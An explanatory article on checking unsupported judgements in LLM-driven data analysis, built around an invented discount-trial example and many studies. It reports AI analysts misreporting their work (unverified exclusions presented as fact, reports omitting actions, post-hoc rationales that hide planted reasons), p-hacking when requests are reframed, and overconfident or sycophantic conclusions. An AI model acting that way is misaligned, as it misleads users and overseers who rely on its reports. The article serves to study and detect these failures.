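# Can a second model or a human critic catch unsupported judgements in LLM-driven data analysis?

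## What does a language model assert that its code does not check?

An AI analyst is a large language model that carries out a data analysis from start to finish. Given a dataset and a question in ordinary language, it writes and runs code, reads the output, writes more code if needed, and then writes a report. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a run as a chain of actions and observations, each of which may change the state of the data, ending in a product such as a report, a chart or a trained model. Researchers have begun to try these systems on clinical data. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one on the outcomes of 7,802 patients with an eye disease.

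Running the code produces computed values, which are the numbers and tables that follow from the code and the data. Everything else the AI analyst asserts is a judgement: a choice it made, the reason it gives for that choice (its justification), an interpretation of the numbers, or a statement of how sure it is. A judgement is unsupported when the data, the computations and the stated premises do not warrant it. Running the code does not check for this, because the code can run without errors whether or not the judgements are supported.

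Programmers who use language models have it easier than data analysts, because the model can run a test suite to check whether its code worked and keep trying until it does. Posit, a company that builds a data analysis agent, draws this contrast in a conference talk. Fa and Culjak (2026) take it further in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, arguing that a failed test rules out a wrong program, whereas one more regression on the same dataset rules out very little about the world and adds another analysis to choose from.

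### One analysis, step by step

In an invented example, a shop runs a trial to learn whether a discount brings customers back. Of the 400 customers who get the discount, 72 (18%) buy again, compared with 60 (15%) of the 400 controls. The AI analyst reports both rates correctly. It also says it dropped 12 accounts "because they were test accounts", though it never looked them up, and it concludes that the discount works.

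The question "Does the discount work?" is ambiguous. It could mean that more customers return, that they spend more, or that the shop earns more after paying for the discount. The AI analyst has to pick one meaning before writing any code. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists the choices made in turning a question into an analysis: a data source, a scope, a meaning for each field and a statistical definition. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) works through a similar business question, which asks for the region with the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. A model could total the revenue instead of averaging it, use the calendar quarter instead of the fiscal one, or group by sales office instead of the customer's region. Each of those queries would run and return the name of a region.

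Suppose the file held 812 accounts and the exclusion left 800. Running the code ensures that 12 rows are removed, but not that they were test accounts or that they should have been excluded. If all 12 were treated customers who bought again, putting them back would raise the treated rate to 84 of 412, or 20.4%, and the gap of 5.4 points would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance (p about 0.04). If all 12 were controls who bought again, the gap would shrink to half a point. These are the extremes, but anything between them remains possible until someone checks the reason for the exclusion. Dutta and Moharir describe a related fault, in which a rationale claims to exclude trial accounts but the query includes them. Anyone can catch that by comparing the two. In the discount report, the sentence and the code agree, so someone would have to look up the accounts to find out whether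 they were test accounts.

The code then computes the standard error of the difference between the two rates as √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400), which is about 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point difference gives a 95% interval from about -2.1 to 8.1 points. The p-value is about 0.25, meaning that if the discount made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in roughly a quarter of such trials. Anyone with the same code, data and software will get the same figures, but that does not show that the code computed the right thing. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side and merged them without a rule for pairing the rows. It got a 25-row table that matched every entry of one list with every entry of the other, and no error message. Zhou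 and colleagues call a run a silent failure when it ends without an explicit error but with a wrong or incomplete result.

The interpretation that the discount works does not follow from the numbers, which are consistent with anything from a 2-point drop in repeat purchases to an 8-point rise. No code checks the step from that interval to the word "works", and a study of data analysis shows that the verdict can change while the estimates stay much the same. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse twenty times whether immigration lowers public support for social policy. When the prompt told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 runs in 20 to 18. Its estimates barely changed. The share that were significantly negative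 rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5. Such a blatant instruction does not show how agents behave in ordinary use, but the result does show that similar estimates can be given opposite verdicts. The lack of a decision rule seems to have made this easier, since twelve of Claude Code's plans under that prompt set no criterion for a verdict, and at least 10 of those runs ended in support.

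In a smaller demonstration, Fa and Culjak told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a US health survey and another to find none, and each reported what it was told to find. The first reported depression scores 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, with an interval that excluded zero. The second reported almost no effect. Fa and Culjak present the two results as conflicting, but the estimates conflict much less than the conclusions do, because on a common scale the second agent's interval runs from -0.050 to +0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate.

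The written report comes last and presents all of this in the same even tone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied coding agents rather than AI analysts, but their distinction between logs and reports applies to both. Software records the log as the tools run, whereas the agent writes the report. Across 5,851 sessions, a final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is expected in a summary. The problem with the 12 accounts is different, because the lookup never happened and nothing in the text would show a reader that it was missing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that agents cite the supporting record for each claim of success and state what remains unverified. By that standard, the AI analyst would have had to write that it had not confirmed the status of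 the accounts.

### Five kinds of statement

It helps to sort the sentences of a report by what would have to be true for a reader to accept them.

| Kind of statement | In the discount report | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Computed value | 72 of 400; 60 of 400 | The number matches the executed output |
| Description of a value | "18% of treated customers bought again" | The field and the filter measure what the words name |
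| Analytic choice with its justification | "Dropped 12 accounts because they were test accounts" | The accounts were test accounts, and test accounts do not belong in the comparison |
| Inference | "The discount works" | The evidence separates an effect from chance and from other causes |
| Stated confidence | A word such as "clearly" in front of "works" | The certainty matches the width of the interval and the checks behind it |

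Only the first kind is safe once the code has run and someone has compared the report with the output. The second can still be wrong. If the "purchases" field also counts replacement shipments, for example, 18% is correct but mislabelled. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from databases and separately checks whether a number matches its result table and whether the query answers the question. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tie each such description to a variable that exists in the program, but they acknowledge that this check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth".

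*Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) instead labels the statements that models generate about charts as direct, derived or speculative. These labels work for a finished chart, where nobody has to defend an exclusion. A data analysis also contains choices made before any output, which are easy to miss because a single adjective can convey them. In "After removing 12 test accounts", the word "test" justifies the exclusion, but the phrase reads like a plain fact.

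### An unsupported judgement can still be true

The discount may well work. If it raised repeat purchases from 15% to 18%, a trial of this size would still fail to reach statistical significance about four times in five. The 12 accounts may really have been test accounts. The AI analyst could be right on both points, but its report would still give the shop no good reason to believe either.

Grading AI analysts only by their answers can miss faulty queries. Dutta and Moharir ran a model on 100 database questions and compared its queries with reference queries. With the plainest prompt, the model got 20 answers right, but 11 of those came from queries that failed the comparison, for example because of a missing filter or a wrong join. Their checker also rejects some valid queries that are written differently from the reference, so 11 is probably too high. Still, a query with a missing filter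 can return the right answer when the filter would have removed nothing, and may return a wrong one after the data changes.

The two flaws in the discount report also differ in kind. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, sort faulty reasoning by whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. "The discount works" does not follow from its premises, the two rates, although they are correct. The problem with the exclusion is its premise, which is unchecked rather than known to be false. A reader can find the first flaw from the report alone but needs the account records to check the second.

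### A reason written afterwards

The justification an AI analyst gives for doing something may not be its actual reason, even though it reads like one. The evidence for this comes from settings other than data analysis, and from open-weight models, whose inner workings researchers can inspect.

Cox and colleagues asked five small models yes-or-no questions and instructed them to reason before answering. Before a model began its reasoning, a simple statistical probe of its internal activity could usually predict its answer, scoring above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). When the researchers pushed that activity towards the wrong answer, the models often gave it and produced reasons to support it, in one case that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The probes did worse on logical deduction, where the models needed the written steps most. So a model's written reasoning sometimes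 helps it reach an answer and sometimes only justifies one it had already settled on, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to the case of the 12 accounts, because they asked models why something was missing. They planted a sentence in a model's private reasoning that told it to leave an item out of a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and gave a reason. The models mostly complied. When asked why the item was absent, three models acknowledged a mild planted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. Otherwise they tended to give a respectable but unrelated reason, such as covering different fields. Acknowledgement fell to between 1% and 18% when the planted reason expressed hatred of humans, but the milder condition is the better guide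 because training gives models an obvious reason not to repeat hateful statements.

A justification logged before a filter ran is better evidence of why the model chose that filter than one that first appears in the report. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, because they had no earlier choice to remember. Once a choice appeared in the conversation, the models' explanations matched it, and when Shkolnikov had supplied a reason in advance, the models gave that reason. However, the results of Cox and colleagues mean that even a justification logged beforehand may not have driven the choice.

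People do this too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if it were their pick. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some justified the response they had rejected. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes explanations that readers find plausible from explanations that are faithful to the process behind a decision. A reviewer should therefore check whether the stated reason holds, in this case by looking up the 12 accounts, rather than try to work out why the AI analyst gave it.

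### Three checks, and how to score a reviewer

That somebody could be a human reviewer or a critic, meaning a second model, or a second session of the same model, that reviews the analysis. A third check is a rerun, in which an AI analyst repeats the analysis and someone compares the results. All three depend on the analysis's artifacts, which are its code, logs, data files and intermediate outputs. A critic that sees only the discount report can object to the conclusion if it works out the interval, but it needs the log to find that no lookup took place. Rerunning the same code will reproduce the 18%, the 15% and the exclusion of the 12 accounts, while a fresh analysis might keep those accounts and so reveal that excluding them was a choice.

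Recall is the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that point to real flaws. The false alarm rate is the share of sound judgements that the reviewer wrongly flags. A reviewer that correctly objects to "the discount works" but mistakenly objects to the description of the 18% has found one of two flaws, and one of its two objections is right, so its recall and precision are both 50%. A reviewer that objects to everything has perfect recall but is useless because it doesn't separate flawed judgements from sound ones.

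The fourth, Cohen's kappa, measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce; 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether logs supported 99 claims by coding agents, and coded the same claims by hand, finding 63 unsupported. The model flagged 33 claims as unsupported, 26 of them correctly. Its recall was therefore 26/63, or 41%, its precision 26/33, or 79%, and its false alarm rate 7/36, or 19%. Model and hand coding agreed on 55 claims, or 56%, but chance alone would give 45%, so kappa is about 0.19. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

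They had also picked the 99 claims to cover each type of verdict, so flawed claims may be far more common in the sample than in ordinary reports, and precision falls when flawed claims are rarer. If only 10 judgements in 100 were unsupported, the model, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 17 sound ones. Its precision would drop from 79% to roughly 19%.

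## How often are these judgements unsupported?

In the most detailed look at a single clinical analysis, Wu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo a published study of treatment for an eye disease. They treated the published results as correct and gave the model the data but not the paper or its code. In nine runs, the model received three outcome definitions and wrote its own analysis plan. In another nine, it received a plan based on the paper's methods section. One run failed, leaving 17 to grade.

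Wu and colleagues compared each summary of results with the execution log line by line and found that the model had reported its own numbers accurately in nearly all runs. The narrative write-ups had more problems. A clinician rated 17 of them on interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with the published findings, and found 8 fully satisfactory, 7 with a minor issue and 2 with clinically meaningful errors. In one of those two, the model called a drug superior on an outcome where the original study had found no difference between drugs. In the other, it wrote that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for less time. A coding error had reversed that effect, but the model described the result as paradoxical and did not suggest that the code might be wrong.

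Some errors recurred in exactly the same form. When the model wrote its own plan, all six runs in two of the three modes of use covered 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, because the code left out eyes with values exactly at a cut-off. With the detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number of eyes, but a different error appeared. The model included the number of injections in the regression formula, although the plan excluded it and explained why. In four of those eight runs, the hazard ratio for starting vision (how much faster patients with better starting vision reached the target) was between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43.

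The figure of 8 in 17 is not a count of sound analyses. Wu and colleagues praised four write-ups for their careful causal language, but two of those came from runs with the wrong number of eyes. The reference analysis was also flawed. It did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and several of its variables violated an assumption of the regression model. The AI analyst repeated both faults, so matching the reference on these points wrongly counted in its favour. It did not check the regression model's assumptions until the researchers asked it to, and then it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

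### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scored models' numbers and conclusions separately. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-astra the raw tables of a large Alzheimer's cohort and 36 claims based on three published studies. For each claim, the models had to answer "supported", "contradicted" or "undetermined" and supply code that reproduced the decisive number. Each model judged every claim three times, giving 108 verdicts per model. Experts set the correct answers after reviewing a reference analysis of each claim and how much its result changed under other reasonable choices of participants, measurements and statistical model.

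The code reproduced the reported numbers in every run, but each model agreed with the experts on only 79 of its 108 verdicts, or 73%. The models could predict some of the answers without any data, with Claude scoring 59% and GPT 41%.

Claude erred mostly by being overconfident. It gave a definite verdict on an undetermined claim 18 times and withheld a warranted verdict 11 times. GPT gave 7 such overconfident verdicts and withheld 22 warranted ones. Neither model called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported. If only the overconfident verdicts count as errors, the error rate is 17% for Claude and 6% for GPT. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues warn about falsely optimistic conclusions that users struggle to detect, but on this test GPT was more often too cautious.

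One claim was that people whose brain scans showed a faster build-up of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's, also declined faster. The experts called it undetermined because the association held up in only 68% of 2,000 repeats with randomly redrawn participants. In one run, Claude called the claim supported because 94% of its alternative analyses were significant, even though its own interval for the association included zero. The alternative analyses all used the same participants, so their agreement was weak evidence that the association would appear in other people.

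GPT's caution is easier to defend. Another claim was that people with two markers of the disease progressed to dementia faster than people with neither. Six of 36 people with both markers progressed, compared with 2 of about 340 with neither. GPT answered "undetermined" because there were so few cases. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the claim was only about its direction, and GPT's own interval was far above the value that would mean no difference.

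An AI analyst can also go wrong earlier, when it picks a statistical test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 425 questions from economics, biology and medicine, each with a reference analysis as the answer key. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether the result was statistically significant on 92.9% of the easy questions but only 58.3% of the hard ones, which called for specialised methods or contained deliberately damaged data. Random guessing would have scored 50%. In one task, the model noticed a few extreme values but still ran an ordinary linear regression and reported a significant association. A test based on ranks, which extreme values barely affect, found none.

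Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Their 97 simulated tasks, mostly from factory quality control, contain checks that must pass before the next analysis is valid. For example, a statistic for how well a process meets its specifications is meaningful only if the process is stable. Across 13 models, agents correctly carried on after 92% of the checks that passed, but correctly stopped or changed course after only 19% of the matching checks that failed. In 174 cases, the agent correctly reported the failed check and had computed it before running the analysis that the check ruled out.

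That scoring is strict, since it penalises a forbidden computation even if the report never uses the result. Peng and colleagues therefore had experts read a sample of reports from 11 of the models, without knowing which model had written each one. Based on the experts' verdicts, the agents relied on invalid evidence in their reports at an estimated 47% of failed checks (interval 31% to 61%). This is the better estimate of unsupported judgements because it is based on what the agents told the reader.

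Pressure to finish the task explains part of the problem. When instructed that a justified stop counted as completion, GPT-6-astra responded correctly to 79% of failed checks, up from 23%. However, its rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, and the other 12 models still responded correctly to fewer than half of the failed checks.

### Accuracy by type of statement

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, alternates between data analysis and literature searches for up to 12 hours and then writes scientific reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports. Scientists checked each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited for it. They found that 85.5% of the statements about data analysis were accurate, compared with 82.1% of those about the literature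 and 57.9% of the synthesis statements, which interpret the two together.

Those percentages work out to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy for synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Synthesis statements are probably less accurate than data analysis statements, but how much less is very uncertain. Edison's own team chose the reports and ran the evaluation. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an outside test in radiation biology, found mixed results across three hypotheses.

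The scientists judged whether a statement was accurate, not whether Kosmos had good grounds for it. In one run, Kosmos concluded that cooling the brains of mice increased the recycling of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and it ruled out increased production from scratch. The human researchers had also pointed to recycling. But as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the data recorded only the levels of these molecules, not the rates at which cells made them. Kosmos's conclusion may be true, but the data did not justify ruling out increased production.

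The largest count comes from finance. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters. They split the memos into 77,272 claims, and an automated verifier compared each claim with the official company documents that the system had used. Writing these memos mostly involves finding and restating figures, so it is related to data analysis but not an example of it. The totals below combine all four systems.

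| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Matching evidence supports the claim | 33,878 | 43.8% |
| Partially verified | Evidence supports the central statement but not every value or detail | 27,014 | 35.0% |
| Unverified | The claim is checkable, but the documents do not settle it | 5,741 | 7.4% |
| Refuted | Matching evidence directly contradicts the claim | 1,063 | 1.4% |
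| Not applicable | The claim is not open to direct factual checking | 9,576 | 12.4% |

A claim labelled "unverified" may be true, but the memo's sources do not support it. The verifier had only the documents for one company and one quarter, so it could neither confirm nor contradict claims about later events. Unverified claims can also be seriously wrong. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found claims that presented later events as established facts and sometimes shaped the whole outlook. The verifier tended to label these claims unverified, so the count of refuted claims is probably too low. The refuted label is fairly reliable, since human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 they checked.

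Only 1.4% of claims were refuted, but the average memo contains about 54 claims, and 40% of memos had at least one refuted claim. If errors fell at random, that share would be 1 − (1 − 0.014)^54, or about 53%. It was lower because errors tended to cluster in the same memos. Codex memos that contained any refuted claim had three on average. Many of these were statements that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. For instance, a Home Depot memo gave comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the figure, 0.8%, was in the earnings release.

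### When the user wants a particular answer

The studies so far mostly asked neutral questions. Real users often hope for a particular answer, and models are known to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) separated the effect of sycophancy on facts from its effect on tone. They gave a model, which they do not name, a summary of statistical results and one of four instructions: describe the results neutrally, be completely honest, search for anything that supports the findings, or search for anything that discredits them. They collected 30 responses for each combination of instruction and data. A second model then judged whether each response misstated what the data showed. The table gives the share that did.

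| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Seek support | Seek flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

With a neutral instruction, only 1 response in 120 was wrong. When told to find flaws, the model dismissed a real effect, citing the sample size or the suspicious regularity of the results. The 100% error rate, which occurred when the model was told to look for support in a sample too small to settle the question, is hard to attribute to flattery. The model mostly declined to claim an effect, but it overclaimed by presenting the result as good evidence that there was none.

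Tone changed much more widely. Under the instruction to find flaws, the judge flagged a shift in tone in 83% to 100% of responses, whatever the data showed. Balani and Panda call this a "tone-only" shift, meaning that the conclusion stays correct. But the judge also applied that label to nearly all the responses whose conclusions it had marked as wrong, so the figure is more safely read as the share whose tone shifted at all. The model ran no code in this experiment and the instructions were extreme, so the results show how far a request can bend an interpretation, but not how often ordinary requests do.

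An AI analyst that runs its own code can also p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant, then reporting it as if it had been planned from the start. The analyst might drop inconvenient data, switch to another outcome or look only at certain customers. If a discount has no effect, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Every number in the resulting report can be correct, but interpreting the p-value as if the analyst had run only one test is an unsupported judgement.

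In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested the two agents on four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find. According to Balani and Panda, both agents refused direct requests for significant results and called them scientific misconduct. But when the prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried one specification after another. How much this inflated the results depended on how much freedom the study's design left them.

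An agent's refusal to p-hack in one setting is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse in another. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) also reports that leading agents declined to select favourable results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta staff use in their everyday work to help interpret A/B tests, which are experiments that show different versions of a product to different users. The model chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code computes every number, and the system rejects any formal report with a table or figure that does not trace back to that code. This design deals with invented numbers, but the agent still recommended p-hacking "in a number of sessions", for example by suggesting that staff remove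 days with unfavourable readings.

Some users asked for help finding a significant result. One wanted to know whether the treatment was significant in any seven-day period, and another asked for valid reasons to remove a date whose removal would make the result significant. Daley and colleagues point out that such searches used to take an analyst hours and now take seconds. Meta has begun to audit completed sessions for these searches, but the report gives no estimate of how common they are.

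### A judgement inside a number

Comparing computed values with the output, which we have treated as enough so far, is not enough when the code counts labels that a model assigned. Suppose the shop from the discount trial wants to know whether the discount led to more complaints, and a model labels 1,000 messages from each group. Each group sent 100 complaints, and the model finds them all. It also mislabels as complaints 2% of the other messages from the control group and 6% of those from the discount group, perhaps because bargain hunters write more bluntly. The code then counts 118 complaints against 154, a significant difference (p about 0.02). This finding is false, even though more than 96% of the labels are right and the code counted them correctly.

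Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels produced by LLMs lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science studies, such as classifying the ideology of political texts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels and compared the conclusions with those from the studies' original human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. Most of the errors were missed effects rather than false ones. Accurate labelling reduced errors less than one might expect. The strongest predictor of error was a p-value close to the 0.05 threshold, where the error rate approached 70%.

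The models in that study are now old, and better ones probably make fewer errors. But the invented example shows that the problem does not depend on poor labelling alone, and it can arise without p-hacking. Baumann and colleagues distinguish it from p-hacking, which exploits choices in the analysis, because the choice of model and prompt alters the data before the analysis begins. Someone who wanted a false result could also exploit that choice. By choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt, the researchers could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

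Models also make judgements when they decide which data to use. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined 790 wrong values from data agents and traced most of them to agents using the wrong portion of the data or misreading outside documents, which checking the arithmetic would not have caught.

### Why these rates cannot be pooled

These results measure different things, so averaging them would not give a meaningful error rate for AI analysts. Even within the memo study, the rate depends on what counts as a failure. It is 1.4% if only refuted claims count, 9% if unverified claims also count, and 44% if partially verified ones do too. The refutation rate is 40% when counted by memo instead of by claim.

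The studies also differ in what they treat as the correct answer. Wu and colleagues used a published analysis, Zhong and colleagues used expert verdicts, Luo and colleagues used company documents, and Balani and Panda used a model's judgement. Any of these can be wrong. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined 193 questions from a biology benchmark and found that only 22 could be settled with a reference statistic from the supplied data. For 4 of those 22, the data did not support the official answer, so an AI analyst that answered them correctly would have lost marks.

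Researchers also choose tasks that are likely to reveal errors. Peng and colleagues built checks that were designed to fail, Miao and colleagues damaged some of their data, and Balani and Panda wrote pushy instructions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 attempts at long research tasks, but a shop can't use that figure to estimate how often a short report on its discount trial will overclaim. The experience at Meta is closest to ordinary work, but it doesn't include a rate.

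A critic would also be less useful where fewer judgements are wrong, because more of its objections would be false alarms. If it had the same recall and false alarm rate as the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried, about 44% of its objections would be right at the Alzheimer's study's error rate of 27%, but only about 3% would be right at the 1.4% rate of refuted claims in the memos.

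## How can a judgement be traced to evidence?

To trace a report, someone splits it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and links each claim to its evidence. Suppose the discount report reads: "After removing 12 test accounts, 18% of treated customers bought again, compared with 15% of controls, so the discount clearly works." That sentence contains at least five claims: the analysis removed 12 accounts, they were test accounts, 18% of one group bought again, 15% of the other did, and the discount works. A reader can now accept the three figures and question the other two claims.

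*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in AI agents, lists two methods from 2023, ALCE and FActScore, that link claims in generated text to retrieved passages. Claims in data analysis are harder to trace because the evidence is often a variable or a line in a log. Splitting a report into claims can also lose part of it. Jin and colleagues tell the model that splits the report to remove rhetorical and hedging text. This would probably remove the word "clearly", so nobody would check whether the report was too confident.

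### Finding the right source for a number

Searching the artifacts for a reported number can turn up a match even when the result is unsupported. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 211 results by hand from research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and found 53 without proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as a different quantity or from a different experiment. One paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. A simple search for matching values accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

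Their own checker also compares words. It counts how many words the sentence shares with the label of the matching entry, and accepts the number only if this count is high enough and exceeds the counts for ten slightly different numbers. For example, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matches an entry labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` with the value 0.87487. Human annotators agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it accepted. But it accepts only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source, so a rejected number may well have one and needs a closer look.

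*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) checks three things about each number that an agent takes from company filings: whether it matches the source, whether it refers to the company, quantity, period and unit that the agent names, and whether an authoritative document supports both the number and that description. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares in a games company. That figure appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. On questions about group holdings, about 91% of the claims by three current models matched a number in the source, but fewer than half attached it to the right company, quantity, period and unit.

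Those questions cover only nine groups, and looking up filings is only part of an AI analyst's work. But the same mistake could easily occur in the discount report if the AI analyst gave one region's repeat-purchase rate as the rate for the whole trial.

Asking the model where its answer came from is not a reliable way to trace it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which a model names the lines of a document that support its answer, then answers the same question from those lines alone. About half of the time, the model did not reproduce its original answer. This is a good reason to record the links between answers and evidence while the analysis is running.

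### Recording the links during the analysis

VeriGraph, Jin and colleagues' system, records them in a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links called edges. Data nodes are the raw files and the variables that the code creates, and claim nodes are sentences. Three types of edge connect the nodes.

| Edge | Connects | Meaning | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Data to data | The code used one variable to compute another | The software reads it from the code |
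| Grounding | Data to claim | A sentence states a computed value | The AI analyst calls `bind` |
| Derivational | Claim to claim | A conclusion rests on earlier claims | The AI analyst calls `infer` |

Each time the AI analyst runs code, the software compares the variables before and after to find which are new or changed. It then reads the code to identify which other variables went into them. The links traced this way don't depend on the AI analyst's own account of its work.

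In practice, VeriGraph does not store this part of the graph separately, because it would have to track every way Python can change a table. Instead, it keeps the original files and all the code in order, so a reviewer can rerun the code up to the point where a variable appeared. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, points out why rerunning matters: a recorded graph is not guaranteed to match what actually ran.

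To use `bind`, the AI analyst writes a sentence with a gap and names the variable that fills it. For example, it could write "{rate} of treated customers bought again" and point to the variable that holds 0.18. The software fills in the number and saves the sentence with the variable's name and its value at that moment. It rejects any sentence that has no gap.

With `infer`, the AI analyst lists existing claims as premises, states a conclusion and gives a reason. The software checks that the premises are existing claims and that neither the conclusion nor the reason is blank, but it does not check that the conclusion follows from the premises. When the analysis ends, the AI analyst submits one or more claims as its answer. The software then follows the edges backwards from those claims and keeps everything it reaches.

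A conclusion is traceable if every claim in it leads back to raw data in this way, a property called reachability. Jin and colleagues argue that the design guarantees this, since `bind` accepts only existing variables and `infer` accepts only existing claims. However, a variable can also hold a number the AI analyst typed in by hand. The instructions forbid hand-typed numbers in claims, but the checks that Jin and colleagues describe would not detect one. In their worked example about restocking warehouses, the AI analyst types the whole inventory table into its code. If it had mistyped a figure, every later step would still have traced back to that table.

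### The discount report as a graph

The main nodes of the discount analysis would look like this.

| Node | Type | Comes from | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File of 812 accounts | Raw data | The shop | Whether the records are right |
| 800 remaining accounts | Data | The file, minus 12 rows | Whether the 12 accounts belong in the trial |
| 0.18 and 0.15 | Data | The 800 accounts | Whether the code counts the right thing |
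| "18% of treated customers bought again" | Claim, by `bind` | 0.18 | Whether the words describe the number |
| "15% of controls bought again" | Claim, by `bind` | 0.15 | Whether the words describe the number |
| "The discount works" | Claim, by `infer` | The two claims above | Whether the conclusion follows |

The graph's edges lead from "the discount works" back through the two sentences, the two rates and the 800 accounts to the original file. This makes the conclusion fully traceable, but it is still unsupported because the gap between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

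A provenance graph can show where a claim came from without showing that the evidence supports it. Jin and colleagues make the same distinction and leave support to a separate judge or auditor.

The graph is still useful because it shows a reviewer where to look. The final `infer` step has only two premises, and neither is about chance. The AI analyst may have computed the confidence interval and then ignored it, but the interval would then be missing from the final graph, since the software keeps only what led to the answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes graphs that can also mark evidence as contradicting a claim, but VeriGraph has no edge for that.

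The AI analyst could also get its excuse for dropping the 12 accounts into the graph by binding the sentence "Removed {n} test accounts" to a variable that holds the number 12. The software would fill in the number, but nothing would check whether the accounts were test accounts.

Something similar happens in one of Jin and colleagues' own examples, a report on card payments that includes the bound claim "Fee rates span 10%–99%". *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025) quotes the documentation for the fee file, which says to multiply the rate by the value of the payment and divide by 10,000. A rate of 99 therefore adds €0.99 to a €100 payment. *DS-STAR* (2025), which describes another data science agent, includes a report on the same data with the same formula and rates from 10 to 99. The numbers 10 and 99 are correct and trace back to the file, but the percent signs make the fees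 look a hundred times too high.

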